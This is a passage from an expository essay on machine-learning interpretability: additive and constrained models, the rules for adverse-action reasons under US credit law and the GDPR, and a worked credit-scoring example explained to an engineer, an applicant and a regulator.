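The longer reason is faithful in one sense, because the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions. Zhong and colleagues add that the lender could have written the same model with two rules, one for each age group, and quoted one in full. But age made no difference to the decision, and the applicant might wait until 21 to reapply and be refused again. The unnecessary age condition protects the lender. Izza and colleagues developed algorithms to remove such conditions from the explanations of decision trees.

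The method also applies to additive models with stepped curves, because a computer can convert them into rules. The paper describes these as the most common models for financial risk scoring. In such a model, each feature contributes separately to the score, but the lender can still withhold those contributions from applicants.

### Properties that hold whoever is looking

Some aspects of interpretability, such as whether a model's features contribute separately, do not depend on the audience. If a model's output is the sum of a curve for age and a curve for income, then a given change in age has the same effect at every income, for engineers and applicants alike. Similarly, x₁ × x₂ is not additive on its original scale, however much the reader knows.

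Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) defend a view of this type in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They hold that interpretability concerns a model's structure and does not depend on data or on knowledge of the subject, so Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. Yet they call their ranking of models subjective, because the designer or user decides what he or she can interpret.

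These two statements are compatible if one is about the model's structure, such as whether it is additive and how many terms it has, and the other is about how much a particular person gets from that structure. The same distinction separates the two properties that Lipton thought were in accord. Whether features contribute separately doesn't depend on the reader, but decomposability does, because an explanation that is intuitive to a cardiologist may mean nothing to a patient.

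### Constraints from the domain

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should design models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports her proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

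Sokol and Flach quote Rudin's account of interpretability, in which it imposes "a set of application-specific constraints on the model". For example, predicted risk may have to rise with a certain measurement, the model may have to obey a law of physics, or the effects of features may have to add up. On this view, additivity is one of several possible constraints, to be used where it fits what people know about the subject. It would be the wrong constraint for a model that warns about two medicines that are dangerous only when taken together.

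This view has a mathematical form. Training looks for the model with the lowest value of

average error + C × interpretability penalty

among the models that meet the constraints. Suppose the penalty is the number of terms. One model has an error of 0.50 with 5 terms, and another has an error of 0.46 with 15. If C is 0.002, the totals are 0.51 and 0.49, so the larger model wins. If C is 0.01, they are 0.55 and 0.61, and the smaller one wins. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to choose C and the penalty.

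Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, apply this approach to insurance premiums. They call a pricing model interpretable if it meets requirements specific to the domain that make cause and effect within the model easy for people to understand, and they list six interpretability and practical requirements:

- The model gives an exact description of each feature's own effect.
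- It shows which features interact, and how.
- It ranks features by importance.
- It contains only important features.
- Its output moves in the expected direction, so a worse claims record leads to a higher premium.
- Its output changes smoothly with certain features.

Their model is a neural additive model with some pairwise terms. Training penalises bends in a curve to keep it smooth. If the contributions at ages 30, 31 and 32 are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, the penalty is |0.20 − 2 × 0.30 + 0.10| = 0.30. For 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which lie on a straight line, it is zero. A penalty can't guarantee that a curve never falls, so for features that need this guarantee, the researchers replace the network with a line through a series of points, each at least as high as the one before.

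Reading a model through its features' separate contributions does not require understanding the network's individual parameters, so this definition of interpretability is less strict than a literal reading of Lipton's. Whether those contributions should be smooth depends on the domain. Actuaries have to justify prices to customers and regulators, and a jump in premium between two neighbouring ages may only reflect a shortage of data. Chang and colleagues complained that, in intensive care, smooth curves hide jumps that might reveal how doctors treat patients.

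Laub and colleagues say that fixed requirements reduce disagreement about whether a model is interpretable. This works once an industry has agreed on the requirements, but until then people disagree about what they should be. Laub and colleagues also leave the number of terms to the modeller's judgement.

They treat identifiability as not directly related to interpretability, which is hard to accept given their first requirement. They centre the curves and discourage overlap between single-feature and pairwise effects, but this does not remove concurvity. Two fitted models could still divide an effect differently between a driver's age and years since passing the test, and each would provide an "exact description" of both features.

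### Structure and scientific content

Rudin includes domain knowledge in the definition of interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues leave it out and use a separate term, calling a model explainable if people can connect its parts to what they already know about the subject. They hold that a model can't be explainable without being at least partly interpretable, because people usually find out what a part does before asking what it corresponds to in nature.

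The reverse is common, and not only in machine learning. Cosmologists use a short formula, with parameters fitted to simulations, to describe how dark matter is spread through a halo, the cloud around a galaxy. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but they can't explain why the curve has that shape. In these terms, the additive model of card fraud with anonymous features is interpretable but not explainable.

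The physics paper also describes tasks for which a readable structure matters little. For example, a network that imitates a slow simulation can be opaque as long as it reproduces the simulation accurately, because physicists already understand the simulation and can check the network against it under many conditions. A hospital has no such simulation of pneumonia, so it can't check a model's risk estimates this way.

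### Reasons for refusing credit

In credit, the law sets part of what an explanation must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation.

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The number of reasons is not fixed, but according to the comment, more than four are unlikely to help.

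For scoring systems, the comment describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Both methods rank contributions measured from a reference group. For a linear model with all applicants as the reference group, each factor's contribution is w(x − μ). The comment therefore assumes that each factor has its own points, as in an additive model, and lets the lender choose the reference.

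A model with interactions does not assign separate points to each factor, so researchers have proposed Shapley values instead. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) gives the example of an applicant whom the model refuses because the predicted chance of default is above 25%. The age of the applicant's credit history accounts for about 59% of the difference from a reference applicant, and the number of credit inquiries in the past 12 months for about 31%. According to the paper, the second figure may be an artefact, because inquiries in the past 24 months are a separate and highly correlated feature. The paper then gives the two counts a joint contribution, so the stated reason becomes "number of inquiries". *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) also treats related features as a block. It compares the applicant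 with people who passed, and the block with the largest contribution becomes the leading candidate for the stated reason.

The rule that reasons must relate only to scored factors seems to exclude some explanations that Zhong and colleagues propose. If the lender's model does not score age, adding "age 20 or under" to the reason would break that rule.

The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular about these notices and complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. But the official interpretation still requires the notices to give the actual reasons, and it makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

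In the European Union, the main source of such duties is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. The Article 29 Working Party, then responsible for official interpretations, had concluded that the regulation requires at least explanations of specific decisions. One proposal for meeting this duty is the counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "had you earned $5,000 more". It measures from the pass mark, whereas the two US methods measure from group averages.

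### One credit model and three readers

Suppose a lender uses this additive model and approves anyone with at least 100 points:

points = 2 × income in thousands of dollars + 10 × years in current job (up to 5) − 30 × missed payments in the past two years

An applicant earns $40,000, has been in the same job for two years and has missed one payment. The application scores 70 points, and the lender refuses it.

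| | Income | Time in job | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 80 | 20 | −30 | 70 |
| Average, just passed | 84 | 40 | −18 | 106 |
| Average, all applicants | 110 | 30 | −12 | 128 |
| Applicant compared with just passed | −4 | −20 | −12 | −36 |
| Applicant compared with all | −30 | −10 | −18 | −58 |

*The engineer* wants to know whether the model works as intended. The first row confirms that it added up the points correctly. But if the software records an unknown starting date as zero years, someone who has held a job for a decade gets no points for it, and their list of contributions looks the same as if they had started yesterday. The list shows where the points are missing, but to find out why, the engineer has to look at the records and notice that suspiciously many applicants have exactly zero years.

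The applicant's notice might list "length of employment" first if the lender compares refused applicants with those who just passed, or "income" first if it compares them with everyone. Both reasons are true, and the official interpretation accepts both methods. With only three features, the lender could list them all, but in a model with 50, the choice of comparison group could determine which reasons the applicant sees.

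Neither notice tells the applicant how to get the missing 30 points. An extra $15,000 of income would be enough if nothing else changed. But if the money comes from a new job, time in job falls to zero and the total rises only to 80. The new job would have to pay $25,000 more than the current one. Staying another year and getting a $10,000 raise would also work. The formula counts income and time in job separately, but changing jobs affects both. Barocas and colleagues use a similar example to show that features don't correspond neatly to actions.

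The formula is more helpful if the applicant wants to contest the decision. If someone else's missed payment was put in the applicant's record by mistake, removing it adds 30 points, and the lender must approve the loan under its own rule. A notice that gave only the top reason would not have mentioned missed payments under either method.

*The regulator* has to judge the lender's practice across many applicants, starting with whether its stated reasons are faithful to the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They also examine a US bank's procedure for choosing reasons by average Shapley contribution, and conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

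Two of the tests they discuss can't conflict when the score is additive and the reference is fixed. Suppose the notice lists time in job and missed payments, and the reference is the group that just passed. The first test resets the listed features to the reference and measures how much of the 36-point shortfall disappears, which is 32 points. The second resets all the other features instead, which removes 4 points, and a good list should keep this figure small. The two figures always add up to 36, so a list that does better on one test also does better on the other. The tests can conflict under the rule about two medicines. If the reference is a patient on neither, an explanation that lists only medicine 1 gets the best possible result on the first test and the worst on the second.

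A regulator may also want to know whether the model puts some group at a disadvantage. Suppose male applicants average 135 points and female applicants average 121. Because the model is additive, the 14-point gap splits exactly into contributions from each feature, perhaps 10 points from time in job and 4 from income. The split shows which feature to investigate, but not whether time in job predicts repayment equally well for both groups.

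How that figure is used also depends on the law. Under the "effects test", a lending policy that treated everyone alike could still be unlawful if it harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that a rule in effect since July 21, 2026 expressly removes this test from Regulation B. The 10 points are as easy to calculate as before, but an examiner who applies only that regulation now has less reason to ask for them.
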